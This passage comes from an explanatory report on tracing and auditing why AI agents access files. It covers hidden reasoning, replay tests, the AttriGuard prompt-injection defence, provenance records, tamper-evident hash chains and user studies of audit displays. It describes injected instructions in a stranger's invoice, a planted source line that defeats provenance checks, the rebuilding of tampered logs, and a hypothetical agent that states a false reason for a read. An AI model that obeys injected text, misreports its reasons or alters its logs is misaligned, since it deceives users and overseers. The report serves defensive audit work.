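The reasoning text can also be missing from the user's own records. *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic* (patrick, 2026) reports that the session logs Claude Code saved to disk contained a 600-character signature and no readable text. The signature is an encrypted copy of the reasoning, and only Anthropic has the key. patrick advises readers to know this "before you promise anyone an audit trail". The transcripts that Anthropic gives to companies also omit the reasoning.

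If the expense assistant worked this way, the user could lose the one sentence that connected the search to the employer's policy. Anthropic says that summaries preserve the key ideas, but the summarising model might leave out where a search word came from, and the user has no original to compare. Asking the assistant to write out its reasoning in the reply may not work either, because several recent Claude models can refuse such requests. The assistant would probably answer an ordinary question about one letter, but it would be writing that explanation after the fact.

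Hidden reasoning also makes independent testing harder. Gema and colleagues could read the full reasoning because they used open-weight models. Outsiders can't run the same test on Claude, because at best they would be judging a summary written by another model.

Users lose less when reasoning is hidden than they would if reasoning text reliably explained why an agent acted. Progress updates make up for part of the loss, since developers can show them to users while keeping the reasoning hidden. The encrypted copy of the reasoning may also matter in a serious dispute. Anthropic's servers can decrypt it, so as long as the log survives, Anthropic could presumably recover the text even though the user can't.

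### Running the agent again without one input

An investigator can also test for a cause without relying on what the agent says. The investigator restores the context as it was before the search and runs the agent several times, then removes one input and runs the agent several more times. If the agent requests the letter much less often without that input, the input was probably a cause. The investigator can stop each run at the request, so nobody has to open the letter again.

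The effect of the input is

*E* = P(access | input present) − P(access | input removed),

where each P is the probability that the access occurs, which the investigator estimates from the runs. Suppose the assistant requests the letter in 18 of 20 runs with the policy's sentence about the reimbursement form, and in 2 of 20 without it. The difference is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, which is large. With so few runs the estimate is still rough, and the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.9.

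This describes what the assistant tends to do, not what happened in the original run. The assistant sometimes requested the letter without the sentence, so it might have opened the letter anyway that time. If the sentence never discourages the assistant from opening the letter, it made the difference in about eight of every nine accesses (0.8 / 0.9), which is good evidence about the original run but not proof.

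### How AttriGuard uses a rerun

He and colleagues built a defence against prompt injection on the same principle. AttriGuard checks each tool call before it runs and tries to determine whether the call comes from the user's request or from outside text that has taken control. In theory, the researchers want the change in the logarithm of the call's probability when the outside text can still inform the agent but no longer steer it:

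*CE* = log *p* − log *p*₀.

Here *p* is the call's probability in the normal context, and *p*₀ is its probability with the steering removed. Commercial models don't usually reveal these probabilities, so AttriGuard runs the step once more and looks for an equivalent call:

1. The agent proposes a tool call.
2. Another model rewrites the text that earlier tool calls returned. It turns code-like structures into plain sentences and commands into descriptions, so an order to send a report becomes a remark that the text calls for one to be sent.
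3. The agent chooses its next action again, with the same earlier actions but the rewritten text.
4. AttriGuard compares the two choices. If the second run uses the same tool with different details, a further model judges whether the original call still fits the user's task.
5. If the call survives, it goes ahead. If not, AttriGuard blocks it and tells the agent to continue with the user's task.

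The main test used 882 attacks in simulated workplace, Slack, travel and banking tasks. On Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the two most effective types of attack succeeded about 33% of the time without a defence and never with AttriGuard. AttriGuard also stopped every attack on Llama 3.3 70B. It reduced performance only slightly overall when there was no attack, although Llama completed about 20% fewer travel tasks. Travel tasks can take up to 18 tool calls, and the model's choices varied enough between runs to cause false alarms.

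The researchers then let an automated attacker study AttriGuard and revise its own text, with up to 200 attempts at each of 61 cases. The attacker succeeded in 6.6% of cases on Gemini and 9.8% on Llama. Against the next best defence tested this way on each model, it succeeded in 29.5% of cases on Gemini and 24.6% on Llama.

AttriGuard would probably block the stranger's invoice. After the rewriting, the agent would read that "the text states that medical letters should be opened", which gives it much less reason to open them. But the employer's policy would still contain the word "reimbursement" after the rewriting, so the agent would probably still run the search, and AttriGuard would allow it as a reasonable way to do what the user asked. It would not show the user that the word came from the policy. AttriGuard is designed to separate the user's intent from outside control, which is a narrower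 task than finding which input led to an access.

It also doesn't cover a user who tells an agent to follow the instructions in a document. If someone asks an agent to complete the to-do list in a file that a stranger can edit, the stranger can add tasks without having to disguise them. He et al. exclude this case from their tests.

### Where replay runs into trouble

Even one rerun per step slows an agent considerably. AttriGuard increased the time for tasks under attack from 11 seconds to about 32 on Gemini, and from 14 to about 41 on Llama. A full comparison needs many more runs. Testing ten inputs one at a time, with 20 runs for each and 20 for the unchanged context, would take 220 runs. Few users would pay for that to learn why an agent opened one letter, though a hospital investigating a breach might.

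The investigator repeats the runs because the model's output varies randomly, and may not be able to turn that randomness off. He et al. set their models to the least random options and still saw occasional differences, mainly because providers can send requests to different machines or configurations. Newer Claude models don't accept changes to those settings.

The result also depends on the step from which the investigator reruns the assistant. The policy influenced the search word, and the search results then led to the letter. If the investigator restores the context just before the assistant read the letter, with the search results already there, and removes only the policy, the assistant will probably still open the letter. The policy will then seem to have had no effect. To see its influence, the investigator has to go back to before the search. But the longer the assistant runs freely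 after that, the more its path can vary for unrelated reasons. AttriGuard avoids this variation by keeping all earlier actions fixed, so it tests only the next step.

Causes can also cover for each other. Suppose the assistant had a saved note that expense claims are called reimbursements, as well as the policy. Replay might then give these invented results:

| Policy sentence | Saved note | Runs that request the letter |
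|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 19 of 20 |
| Removed | Present | 18 of 20 |
| Present | Removed | 18 of 20 |
| Removed | Removed | 2 of 20 |

Removing either input alone makes almost no difference, so an investigator who tested them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. Testing every combination solves this, but the number of combinations doubles with each added input. Ten inputs have 1,024 combinations, so testing each one 20 times would take 20,480 runs.

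Finally, replay requires that someone stored the original context and that the model will accept an edited version of it. On the newest Claude models, Anthropic's interface checks whether anyone has changed the messages before a piece of saved reasoning, and it can reject the request if so. An investigator could still edit the latest tool result and let Claude continue from there, but editing something earlier while keeping the reasoning that followed it may fail. Saved reasoning from Claude Fable 5.2 works only in the account that produced it or one linked to it, so an outside investigator would need the account holder's cooperation to replay the run from the middle.

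## What must a record contain to show why a file was opened?

Replaying a run and checking an agent's stated reason both depend on records made during the run. A list of 41 file names isn't enough for either. To work out why the assistant opened the clinic's letter, an investigator needs to know which search found it, which model call requested that search, and what text was in the context at the time.

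### The path back from the letter

Much of the work on provenance builds on PROV, a standard that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013. PROV has three basic terms. An entity is a thing, such as a file, a list of search results or the user's request. An activity is something that happens over time, such as a search or a model call. An agent is whoever or whatever is responsible for an activity, so the user and the expense assistant are both agents. PROV also names the links between them, such as when an activity "used" an entity or one agent "acted on behalf of" another.

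In this graph of the expense request, square brackets mark entities and round brackets mark activities. Time runs down the page.

```
  [user's request]      [expense policy]
            \              /
     (model call 3: choose a search)
                   |
  (search the drive for "reimbursement")
                   |
           [list of 38 files]
                   |
  (model call 4: choose files to read)
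                   |
        (read "Letter 12 June")
                   |
         [text of the letter]
                   |
   (model call 5: check the calendar)
                   |
   [calendar entry]      [bill, ticket, receipts]
            \              /
    (model call 6: add up the expenses)
                   |
          [total for October]
```

The investigator starts at the letter and works backwards. The assistant found the letter in the results of a search for "reimbursement". The model call that requested the search had the user's request and the expense policy in its context. Only the policy contains that word, so the assistant probably got it from there.

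That answer is only probable, because a model call uses its whole context. When the assistant chose its search word, the context also held the developer's instructions, the tool descriptions, the hotel bill and the train ticket. A complete graph would have a line from each of them to model call 3. The graph above leaves them out because we already know what happened with the expense request, but a program that records a real run can't predict which texts will matter, so it has to list them all.

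A program could store the search and the read as two short log entries:

```json
[
  {
    "id": "search-1",
    "time": "2026-11-03T09:58:07Z",
    "operation": "search_files",
    "query": "reimbursement",
    "requested_by": "model-call-3",
    "context": ["request-1", "instructions", "tools",
                "hotel-bill", "train-ticket", "expense-policy"]
  },
  {
    "id": "read-29",
    "time": "2026-11-03T09:58:15Z",
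    "actor": "expense-assistant",
    "on_behalf_of": "user-1047",
    "operation": "read_file",
    "file": "Letter 12 June",
    "permission": "files.read",
    "requested_by": "model-call-4",
    "found_by": "search-1",
    "content_hash": "9f31...",
    "stated_reason": "Check files that mention reimbursement"
  }
]
```

The Windows and Microsoft 365 logs have no equivalent of "requested_by", "found_by" or "context", the fields that lead back to the policy. The content hash, a short fingerprint of the letter's text, lets someone check later whether the file on the drive is still the version the assistant read. The model wrote the stated reason, and the program around it filled in everything else.

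PROV has no separate terms for prompts or model calls, so developers who apply it to AI agents have to choose their own. Zhang (2026) notes in *Agent libOS* that PROV-AGENT extends the standard to agent workflows. A model call can then appear in the same graph as the ordinary processing steps around it.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agent traces, separates influence from support. The graph shows that the letter influenced the run by sending the assistant to the calendar, but that only the bill, the ticket and the receipts support the total. The survey proposes two views of the same run to show this difference. The process view includes every step and answers "Why did you open my letter?" The evidence view keeps mainly the links between sources and conclusions and answers "Did anything in the letter end up in my expense claim?" The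 letter might well get a "candidate" link in the evidence view, which marks places where text could have flowed from a source into a conclusion but nobody has established support.

### Three places to collect evidence

A developer can collect this information inside the agent program, at the connector or in the operating system. Each place misses something.

| Place | What it can record | What it misses |
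|---|---|---|
| Agent program | The context, model calls, tool calls and results | Files that a shell command opened without returning any of their text |
| Connector | The search and file requests that reached the service | The user's request, the policy and any files on the laptop |
| Operating system | Every file that a program on the laptop opened | Files that a cloud service opened on its own servers, and the reason for any read |

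The connector's one advantage over the agent program is that it can record the request it received without relying on the agent's own account of what it did. Its log could prove that the assistant searched for "reimbursement", but it wouldn't show that the word was in the employer's policy.

According to Zhang, AgentSight matches the messages between an agent and its model to effects observed in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles programs' requests to open files. Suppose the model's reply contains a shell command that searches a folder, and the kernel then records a process opening 3,000 files. If the agent started that process a moment after the reply arrived, an investigator can attribute all 3,000 accesses to one tool call.

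Matching by time and process is less certain when several agents run at once or when a command keeps opening files long after the model issued it. It is also less useful for files on a cloud drive, because the laptop's kernel then handles only network traffic.

The agent program is the best place to record the context, because the program assembles it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) proposes a record at each of eight points where an agent program moves information between the model's context, the history of the run, long-term memory and the outside world. When the expense policy enters the context, for example, the program would store the policy's source, a hash of its text and the tool call that fetched it. When the assistant runs the search, the program would store the search word, the permission and the texts that fed into the choice.

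These records matter more as a run gets longer. When the context fills up, many agent programs replace older text with a summary, a step called compaction. After 41 files, the summary might keep "look for reimbursement forms" but drop the fact that the phrase came from the policy. In one set of tests that Shah and Kathrotia cite, compaction preserved an average of only 17% of the constraints users had set. Those tests measured the loss of instructions, not sources, but a summary can lose either. If the program records both the original text and the summary, the investigator can still trace the phrase to the policy.

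Stored memory creates a similar break between sessions. If the assistant opens the "Health" folder in October because of a note from March, the record should identify the session and the text that the note came from. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) lists provenance, meaning the source, the time and any changes along the way, among six properties to check in anything an agent stores. In the 435 works it reviews, researchers paid more attention to storing and retrieving information than to controlling it.

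The program should also identify each text's source from the tool call that fetched it, not from what the text says. A stranger's invoice could contain the words "Source: user's request", which a badly designed program might copy into the record. Shah and Kathrotia describe a study in which one planted line defeated a simple provenance check in most of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged.

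To test their design, Shah and Kathrotia ran 240 multi-step tasks, half of them with a deliberate fault, such as an injected instruction or a constraint lost in compaction. They then traced each fault backwards through the records. The full records led to the exact step where the fault began in 98.3% of the faulty runs, compared with 16.7% for a log of tool calls alone. Records without the fields that connect a step's input text to its output text led to the exact step in only 48.3%.

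The 98.3% figure probably overstates how well this would work elsewhere, because the researchers chose the faults and designed the records to catch those types of fault. The drop to 48.3% is more informative because it suggests how much an investigator loses when a record lists every step but omits the links between them.

### Agent libOS: recorded links without a claim about causes

Agent libOS, which Zhang developed at Tsinghua University, is a software layer between an agent and the resources it uses. Every protected operation goes through this layer, which records it in a tree with the model call, tool call, permission decision, any human approval and the result. For the expense request, the branch for the clinic's letter would link the model call to the file read and include the permission that allowed it.

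For each model call, Agent libOS also lists the stored material it considered and records whether each item went into the context, and why. An item might be left out because the agent lacked permission or the context had no room. If an item went in, the list shows whether the model received the full text, a condensed version or only part of it. An investigator could confirm that the employer's policy was in the context, word for word, when the assistant chose "reimbursement".

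Zhang calls the recorded connections "causal links" but says that Agent libOS makes no "semantic-causation claim". The links show which model call led to which tool call and which permission covered it, but not which sentence in the context led the model to its choice. Zhang contrasts this with AttriGuard, which reruns a step to test whether outside text was responsible.

This restraint is right, though the word "causal" could be read as a stronger claim. If the context held both the employer's policy and a saved note that used the word "reimbursement", Agent libOS would list both, and its links would be the same whichever one had influenced the model. The list would still be useful, because the investigator could see from it which two texts to remove in a replay test.

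The system also records an operation before it starts. If the laptop crashes while the assistant is opening the letter, the entry remains, with its outcome listed as "unknown". Many programs would instead treat the missing reply as a failure, and the user might wrongly conclude that the assistant never saw the letter.

In 33 tasks, Agent libOS had a matching audit record for every operation it was known to have performed. The tasks followed fixed plans, so they tested the recorder and not a model's judgement. Zhang notes that complete evidence doesn't mean the action was safe or the model reasoned correctly. An administrator with direct access to the database could still change the records.

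### Five conditions for an audit

The expense assistant's record might satisfy the user but be inadequate for an employer who must decide whether anyone broke a rule. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sets out five conditions that a record must meet before an auditor can reach a defensible verdict.

| Condition | Auditor's question | What the expense record needs |
|---|---|---|
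| Action recoverability | What happened? | All 41 reads and the calendar lookup, with enough detail to reconstruct them |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Failed searches, retries, approvals and work passed to other agents |
| Policy checkability | Did it comply? | Every field that the employer's rules refer to |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The chain from the user through the assistant and any sub-agent to the drive |
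| Evidence integrity | Is the evidence trustworthy? | Protection against undetected changes |

For the first condition, Nian and colleagues separate coverage, the share of relevant actions that appear in the record, from fidelity, the share of required fields that the record keeps for each action. If the log has all 41 reads but only four of the five fields an auditor needs for each, its coverage is 100% and its fidelity is 80%. If the missing field is the search word, the other four are of little use to someone asking about the letter.

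The second condition can change how the same read looks. Suppose the assistant tried to open the whole "Health" folder, was denied access, and then reached the letter through a search. A record with only successful reads would make this look like an ordinary search for receipts.

The policy condition has the most exact result. An auditor checking a rule against the record may find that the agent complied, that it violated the rule, or that the record can't settle the question. Suppose the employer lets assistants open medical files only after the user approves. An auditor then has to know which files were medical and which ones the user approved. If the log format has no field for the type of file, the auditor can't decide whether the agent complied for any of the 41 files. Nian and colleagues prove more generally that one missing field can make a whole class of rules uncheckable, however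 many events the log contains. The result isn't deep, as they say, but it means an organisation should write its rules before it chooses its log format.

The five questions do not cover why the assistant opened a file. If the employer's only rule is that assistants may read anything on the drive, an auditor could establish that the assistant opened the letter for user 1047, that it followed the rule, and that nobody had altered the evidence. The user would still not know about the word in the expense policy. Lifecycle coverage comes closest to filling this gap, and Nian and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary traces show what each step did but not what it relied on. An employer that wants to answer the user's question should therefore also require the record to list the texts in the context at each model call.

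None of the approaches that Nian and colleagues surveyed met all five conditions, and only two protected their records against undetected changes. Wang and colleagues found similar gaps in 71 works on tracing and provenance. Few systems combined detailed provenance with several uses, such as security checks, debugging and audit, and few reported any protection against tampering.

Wang and colleagues also found no benchmark that tests the complete chain of provenance. Some benchmarks check whether sources support an answer, and others check whether a tool call was safe or which step caused a failure. A developer that says its records trace the letter back to the policy therefore has no standard test to prove it. Wang and colleagues may have missed a suitable benchmark, because they built their survey by following citations from 15 starting works and did all the coding themselves without an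 independent check.

### Proposed log formats

If the drive, the calendar and the assistant's developer each keep records in their own format, an investigator has to translate between them before following any links. Two Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) drafts address this. OpenTelemetry, the common logging format that Claude Code can use, also has conventions for AI systems.

| Format | What it would show about the letter | Status |
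|---|---|---|
| Agent Audit Trail | The order of steps, with the search word and the reasoning only as hashes | Individual IETF draft, version 01 of August 19, 2026, expires February 19, 2027 |
| Auditing architecture | A link from the read to the request or action that led to it | Individual IETF draft, version 01 of September 7, 2026, expires March 11, 2027 |
| OpenTelemetry's AI conventions | The time, component and tool call for each step | Already in use in tracing tools |

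An individual draft is a proposal that the IETF has not adopted, and its author can replace it at any time. Neither draft is a standard, so a company that builds on one now may have to change its logs later. The IETF's *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* proposes a broader effort to define shared protocols and data formats for this purpose.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) specifies the more detailed of the two draft formats. Each entry identifies the agent, the session, the type of action and the outcome, and includes a hash of the previous entry. To protect privacy, the format forbids raw inputs and outputs. The entry for the assistant's search would contain the tool's name and a hash of the search terms, but not the word "reimbursement". An investigator who suspected that word could hash the same request and compare the hashes, but otherwise would need the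 original text from a separate system, if somebody had kept it.

The field "parent_record_id" in this format is also easy to misread, because it points to whichever entry came immediately before. If the assistant read "Form 7" and then the clinic's letter, the letter's "parent" would be the entry for "Form 7", even though that form had nothing to do with why the assistant opened the letter.

Sharif's draft requires an AI system that counts as high-risk in EU law to log its authorisation decision before it changes outside data, moves money or passes work to another agent. Reading a file isn't on that list, so the assistant could open the letter first and log it afterwards.

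*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes four types of record. Interaction records hold prompts and approvals, action records hold operations such as a file read, delegation records show who passed authority to whom, and authorisation records show how permissions changed. The user, the agent and the outside service each produce records, which are linked by a shared trace number.

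In the sample records, an action's "parent_id" points to the interaction that motivated it. For the expense request, a minimal implementation would link all 41 reads directly to the user's request, which would be accurate but would omit the search and the policy. In the sample, an action can also be the parent of a later one, so a developer could link the read of the letter to the search, and the search to the request. The authorisation records would add the date in the spring when the user connected the drive.

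Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that the architecture can't help if a service refuses to record what happened or if all the parties collude. The field names in their examples are placeholders, so developers can't yet rely on them to make two companies' logs compatible.

Companies already use OpenTelemetry. Shah and Kathrotia found that its AI records include times, components and tool-call numbers, but not how trustworthy or sensitive each source is, what a summary left out, or how often an agent reused one approval. In their 240 test runs, records of this type led to the exact faulty step in 10.8% of the faulty runs, which was worse than the plain log of tool calls. A developer could add the missing fields, which is probably easier than persuading companies to switch formats.

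### A three-entry hash chain

With any of these formats, someone could edit the log afterwards. For example, an assistant's developer might want to remove the clinic's letter from it before a customer complains. A hash chain makes such an edit detectable.

A hash function turns text of any length into a short value. Sharif's draft uses a common one, SHA-256, which produces 64 characters. The same text always gives the same value, but changing a single letter gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same value. In a hash chain, every entry contains the hash of the entry before it:

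previous hash in entry *N* = SHA-256(entry *N* − 1).

The program has to write each entry in a standard layout before hashing it, because an extra space would change the result. Here is a chain for part of the expense request, with invented hashes shortened to four characters:

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search for "reimbursement" | none | 7c1e |
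| 2 | Read "Letter 12 June" | 7c1e | b904 |
| 3 | Return total | b904 | 52af |

Suppose someone changes entry 2 to "Read 'Form 7'". The hash of entry 2 is now e6d3, but entry 3 still contains b904. Anyone who recalculates the hashes will see the mismatch, but it won't show what entry 2 originally contained, who changed it or when.

The chain protects its last entry less well. If someone changes the total in entry 3, no later entry will reveal the change. Someone could also delete entry 3 and leave a shorter chain that passes every check. Sharif addresses this with a closing entry containing the number of entries and a combined hash of the session, but someone who can rewrite the end of the log can rewrite that entry too.

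Anyone who controls the whole log can go further and rebuild it. After changing entry 2, they put its new hash into entry 3 and recalculate the hash of entry 3:

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search for "reimbursement" | none | 7c1e |
| 2 | Read "Form 7" | 7c1e | e6d3 |
| 3 | Return total | e6d3 | 19c0 |

Every link now matches, and the log itself contains no evidence that the assistant read the clinic's letter. A computer can rebuild even a long chain quickly.

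An outside copy of the final hash reveals the change. If the user's employer received "52af" on November 3, the rebuilt chain won't match because it ends in "19c0". The employer needs only the hash, not the letter's name or anything else in the log. Sharif recommends keeping session hashes in a separate store where entries can be added but not removed. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose an independent log that issues a receipt for each important record, and suggest using several such logs where one might be compromised.

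If the developer sends a hash to the employer only at midnight, it can edit the log and rebuild the chain at any time before then. The employer also can't recover the original entry from the hash, so it would know that the developer had changed something but not that it was the letter.

A digital signature on each entry also helps protect the log, because anyone who wants to change an entry then needs the signing key as well as the log. Nian and colleagues rank protection on four levels, from weakest to strongest: none, logs that only allow additions, logs with hash chains, and signed logs. But if the assistant's developer holds both the log and the key, it can sign altered entries as easily as the originals. Signatures therefore protect the developer's customers only from tampering by other people, so an outside copy is needed to help protect them from the developer.

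None of this detects an entry that was never written. If the assistant's program doesn't log its read of the letter, the other entries still form an unbroken chain. Comparing the chain with the drive's own log would reveal the gap, since the drive would list 41 reads and the chain only 40. Both IETF drafts therefore prefer a recorder independent of the agent, although they also allow agents to record themselves.

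### An intact record with a false reason

Suppose a stranger's invoice contained an instruction to open medical letters, and the assistant followed it but gave its reason as "Check files that mention reimbursement". The program stores that sentence, adds it to the hash chain and sends a copy of the final hash to the employer. Every check will pass even though the stated reason is false, because the checks establish only that the assistant wrote the sentence on November 3 and that nobody has changed it since.

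Other protections have the same limit. Attestation, which Kühlewind and Birkholz include as an option, can provide evidence of what software produced a record and how it was configured, but it can't show that a model gave its real reason. Sharif's format can store a hash of the model's reasoning, which would let someone confirm that a copy is genuine. But if the developer keeps the reasoning hidden, the user has no copy to check.

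The best remedy is to label each field with its source. Wang and colleagues compare systems partly by the origin of the links they record. In the log entries for the clinic's letter, the program observed the search word, the file name and the list of texts in the context, while the model supplied the stated reason. If the list includes a stranger's invoice that the stated reason doesn't mention, an investigator should open the invoice and perhaps run a replay test. If the log stored only the stated reason, the investigator would have no cause to check the invoice.

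### What the records cost

Recording what the agent program observes adds little overhead. The table applies three sets of published figures to the 41 reads in the expense request. It counts one record for each tool call and another for its result where the source treats them separately.

| Source | What it measured | Added delay | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and Kathrotia | Hash-chained records, without model-based checks | About 1.6 milliseconds | About 46 kilobytes |
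| Sharif | Signed, hash-chained records | About 0.16 seconds | 41–66 kilobytes |
| Nian and colleagues | A check before each action, with tamper-evident records | About 0.34 seconds | – |

The figures aren't directly comparable, because the systems do different amounts of work on different computers. But even the slowest adds about a third of a second to a task that takes about a minute. Sharif's first version, from March, estimated that a busy agent producing 10,000 records a day would need 10–20 megabytes of storage a day, or at most about 7 gigabytes a year, before compression.

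A program can compare two hashes almost instantly, but checking whether a summary has preserved the user's instructions may require another model call. That call adds a delay and gives an attacker another model to mislead.

The original text also takes up more space than the records about it. In a longer run with 50 model calls and 400 kilobytes of context per call, saving every context in full would take 20 megabytes. Most of each context repeats the one before, so a program can use much less space by storing each text once and listing its hash for every model call that used it. Screenshots are harder to shrink. Shah and Kathrotia estimate that an agent that works from screenshots could produce hundreds of megabytes to gigabytes of images over a thousand recorded steps, compared with about half a megabyte for the records.

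Companies therefore have a reason to keep the hashes and delete the text. Agent libOS has an optional setting that gradually reduces stored model calls from full text to a summary and then to a hash. Once only the hash was left, the record could still show that the expense policy was in the context. But if the employer had since rewritten the policy and kept no old copy, nobody could check whether the old version had contained the word "reimbursement".

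## Do people understand what happened when shown the record?

A complete record helps the user only if they can find the clinic's letter in it and work out how the assistant came to open it. Developers have to decide how much of the record to display. In early 2026, Anthropic made Claude Code display less of it, and many users complained.

### "Read 3 files"

Claude Code used to show the name of each file as it was read. Its default view then began to group these reads into lines such as "Read 3 files". In the release notes for version 2.1.20, dated January 27, Anthropic (2026) mentions only that the grouped lines now use the present tense during a read and the past tense afterwards, so a user who read them wouldn't have learned where the file names had gone.

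The argument reached Hacker News on February 11. Several people said that a bare count of files was useless, and one suggested that Claude Code might as well show a spinner. Another asked whether a user could ever tell from the count that the model was on the right track.

Others used the file names to steer the agent. One programmer often noticed from them that Claude needed more context, and interrupted it before it wasted effort. A chief technology officer wanted to see what Claude was reading in the first three seconds and then turn to other work. The officer explained that files containing the word "payment" can belong to different parts of a company's software, and that agents go wrong in this way at least once a day. The expense assistant's search for "reimbursement" went wrong in much the same way.

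Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied that the agent now produces far too much output to show in full. At first it could work alone for less than 30 seconds before going wrong, but by February it often ran for minutes, hours or days. Cat Wu, the head of product, later told Willison about having to monitor every little thing Claude Code tried to do in the early days. The terminal, the text window where many people use Claude Code, has little space and only one font size. Cherny said that Anthropic's staff had tried the new design for more than a month and that most users preferred it, though he gave no figures. He conceded that the design had "missed the mark for a subset of our users".

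He also said that some terminals are slow to draw a lot of text. Users disputed this, pointing out that terminals have handled about a megabyte per second for decades. But speed was the weaker part of his case, because a faster terminal would not help anyone read 3,000 file names.

Anthropic first tried to fix this by changing what "verbose mode" does. According to bcherny, the setting now shows file paths again, and pressing Ctrl+O shows more, including the output of sub-agents. Some users were still unhappy because they associated the name with a lot of text and wanted only the paths. One had scripts that relied on the old verbose output. bcherny agreed that the team probably should have renamed the mode.

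The choice between brief and detailed output matters even more to people who use screen readers. One user who hears the output line by line said the old file paths had been a usable middle ground, because listeners can't skip a long transcript the way sighted people can.

On February 17, version 2.1.45 began showing the current file or search pattern beneath the summary line, but only while Claude is working on it. The condensed view remained the default. *Claude Code hid file-access data* (Sawers, 2026) reports that a new open-source tool for observing the agent had appeared by then.

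The February change helps someone who is watching at the right moment. If the expense assistant used the same display, the user might see the word "reimbursement" during the search and could stop the assistant before it read anything. Once it started reading, "Letter 12 June" would appear for perhaps a second. Someone who came back later would see only that the assistant had read 38 files.

### What people wanted to know afterwards

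Most of the programmers in that argument wanted to correct the agent while it worked. *What Did It Actually Do?* (Peng and Li, 2026) examines what people want once it has finished. Peng and Li interviewed 16 people aged 20 to 38 about OpenClaw and similar agents, ranging from people with little technical knowledge to experts who had deployed agents. Some had used OpenClaw, while others knew it only from news, tutorials or friends.

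Before the interviews, Peng and Li collected security advisories, news reports, tutorials and online discussions about OpenClaw. They used these to write two scenarios, one about installing a third-party skill and one about asking an agent to get a programming project running. They then asked participants what the agent could do in each case and what it might leave behind.

Fourteen of the 16 had often approached agents out of urgency, pressure or social influence, without first weighing the risks. One said they had started because they felt they would otherwise "be left behind". Some would have let a technical friend install the agent and trusted the friend's judgement over their own.

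Twelve participants recognised that skills could be dangerous but had no concrete idea what one could do. One participant didn't know whether a skill ran code or only gave the agent instructions (it can do both). Another couldn't decide whether to think of a skill as an extension, a script or "just a smarter prompt", which seemed to them to differ greatly in danger.

Participants also underestimated how much an agent could access. They thought of documents and the keys that programs use to log in to services, but tended to forget browser passwords, system settings and programs running in the background. One had assumed that the agent would keep asking for permission. People were also vague about the precautions they named. For example, a participant had heard that they should use Docker, which separates a program from the rest of the computer, but couldn't explain what it would protect them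 from.

Several participants said the hardest part was knowing afterwards what had happened during the task. They weren't sure they could tell what the agent had changed, or whether uninstalling it would remove everything. They wanted an account of what it had touched, changed, downloaded and opened, and why, and didn't think more warnings beforehand would replace this. One participant said that if the agent had changed five things, they would want to know what led to each, because otherwise they couldn't tell "what was intentional and what was weird". Another cared less about the history than about what was still on the computer.

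Peng and Li recruited partly through online AI communities and personal referrals, so 14 of 16 is not an estimate for users in general. They also showed participants rough designs for a task timeline, a list of changes and other audit displays. People may say yes to a display when shown one and then never open it at home. The participants' confusion about skills and access is harder to dismiss, because it came out when the interviewers asked for specifics.

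### The five views of AgentTrace

Peng and Li then designed AgentTrace, an interface that shows a finished run in five linked views. The table illustrates each view with the expense request.

| View | What it shows | For the expense request |
|---|---|---|
| Task timeline | The main steps in order, with details on demand | Read the travel folder, searched the drive, read the results, checked the calendar |
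| Resource touch map | Files, accounts and other things the agent touched, which it can group by type or sensitivity | 41 files and a calendar |
| Permission history | The tool, account and approval behind each step | The access that the user granted in the spring |
| Provenance inspector | The most relevant trigger for each step | The search followed from the expense policy |
| Persistent change summary | Whatever remains after the task | Nothing, because the assistant only read files |

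The provenance inspector, the view that addresses why an agent took a step, can link that step to the user's request, a skill's instructions, a tool's reply, a stored memory or a web page. Peng and Li want it to give users enough information to understand the step or become suspicious of it, but they don't claim that it establishes what caused the step.

To test the design, they recruited 12 new participants, all of whom had used language models before. Each participant inspected three finished tasks:

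- An agent got a programming project running, but also edited settings that affect the user's whole account and installed extra packages.
- An agent installed a third-party skill to connect to an outside service, and the skill brought in downloads and access beyond the immediate task.
- An agent set up a local service successfully, but left behind an open network port, a configuration file and a background process or scheduled job.

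Participants saw each task both in AgentTrace and as a more conventional chat-style summary with a simplified text log. They answered factual questions about what the agent had done, picked out risky actions and explained what they would inspect or undo. They also rated their own understanding and confidence.

| Measure | Summary and log | AgentTrace |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers about what happened | 61.3% | 84.7% |
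| Risky actions found, out of 5 | 2.1 | 3.8 |
| Recovery plan, out of 4 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| Perceived understanding, out of 7 | 3.6 | 5.9 |
| Confidence in judging safety, out of 7 | 3.1 | 5.4 |

These differences are large for such a small test and are unlikely to be due to chance alone. With the summary and log, people usually noticed that the agent had installed packages but often missed the edited settings and the open port. Their recovery plans were vague, such as "I would uninstall it". With AgentTrace, they more often named the specific file, package or scheduled job that needed attention.

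A real product may well help users less than these results suggest. AgentTrace was a mock-up, and Peng and Li prepared the traces, so nobody tested whether software could produce such a clear account from an ordinary run. Each participant also saw the same task in both displays and could carry answers from the first to the second. Peng and Li varied the order, which spread this advantage across both displays but didn't remove it. Comparing only the scores from first viewings would be cleaner.

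The questions also suited the design, because the test covered lasting changes and one view lists them. The result usefully shows that people can find these changes when a display puts them in one place, but the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of the layout from the benefit of having more information than a simplified log.

The results are less encouraging for unwanted reading than the scores suggest. Participants most often praised the timeline, the permission history and the summary of lasting changes. For the expense request, that summary would be empty, and a user might conclude that nothing important had happened. Some participants found the provenance inspector less intuitive than the other views, especially when they had to distinguish what the user had asked for from what a skill required or the agent had planned. A user would need to make that kind of distinction to understand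 how the agent got from the expense policy to the clinic's letter.

### Small errors in long traces

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked their participants the harder question of whether the agent's answer was right. They ran three studies of 12 people each with Magentic-UI, a system whose agent can browse the web, run code and use files. All the participants worked at a large technology company and had some experience with agents.

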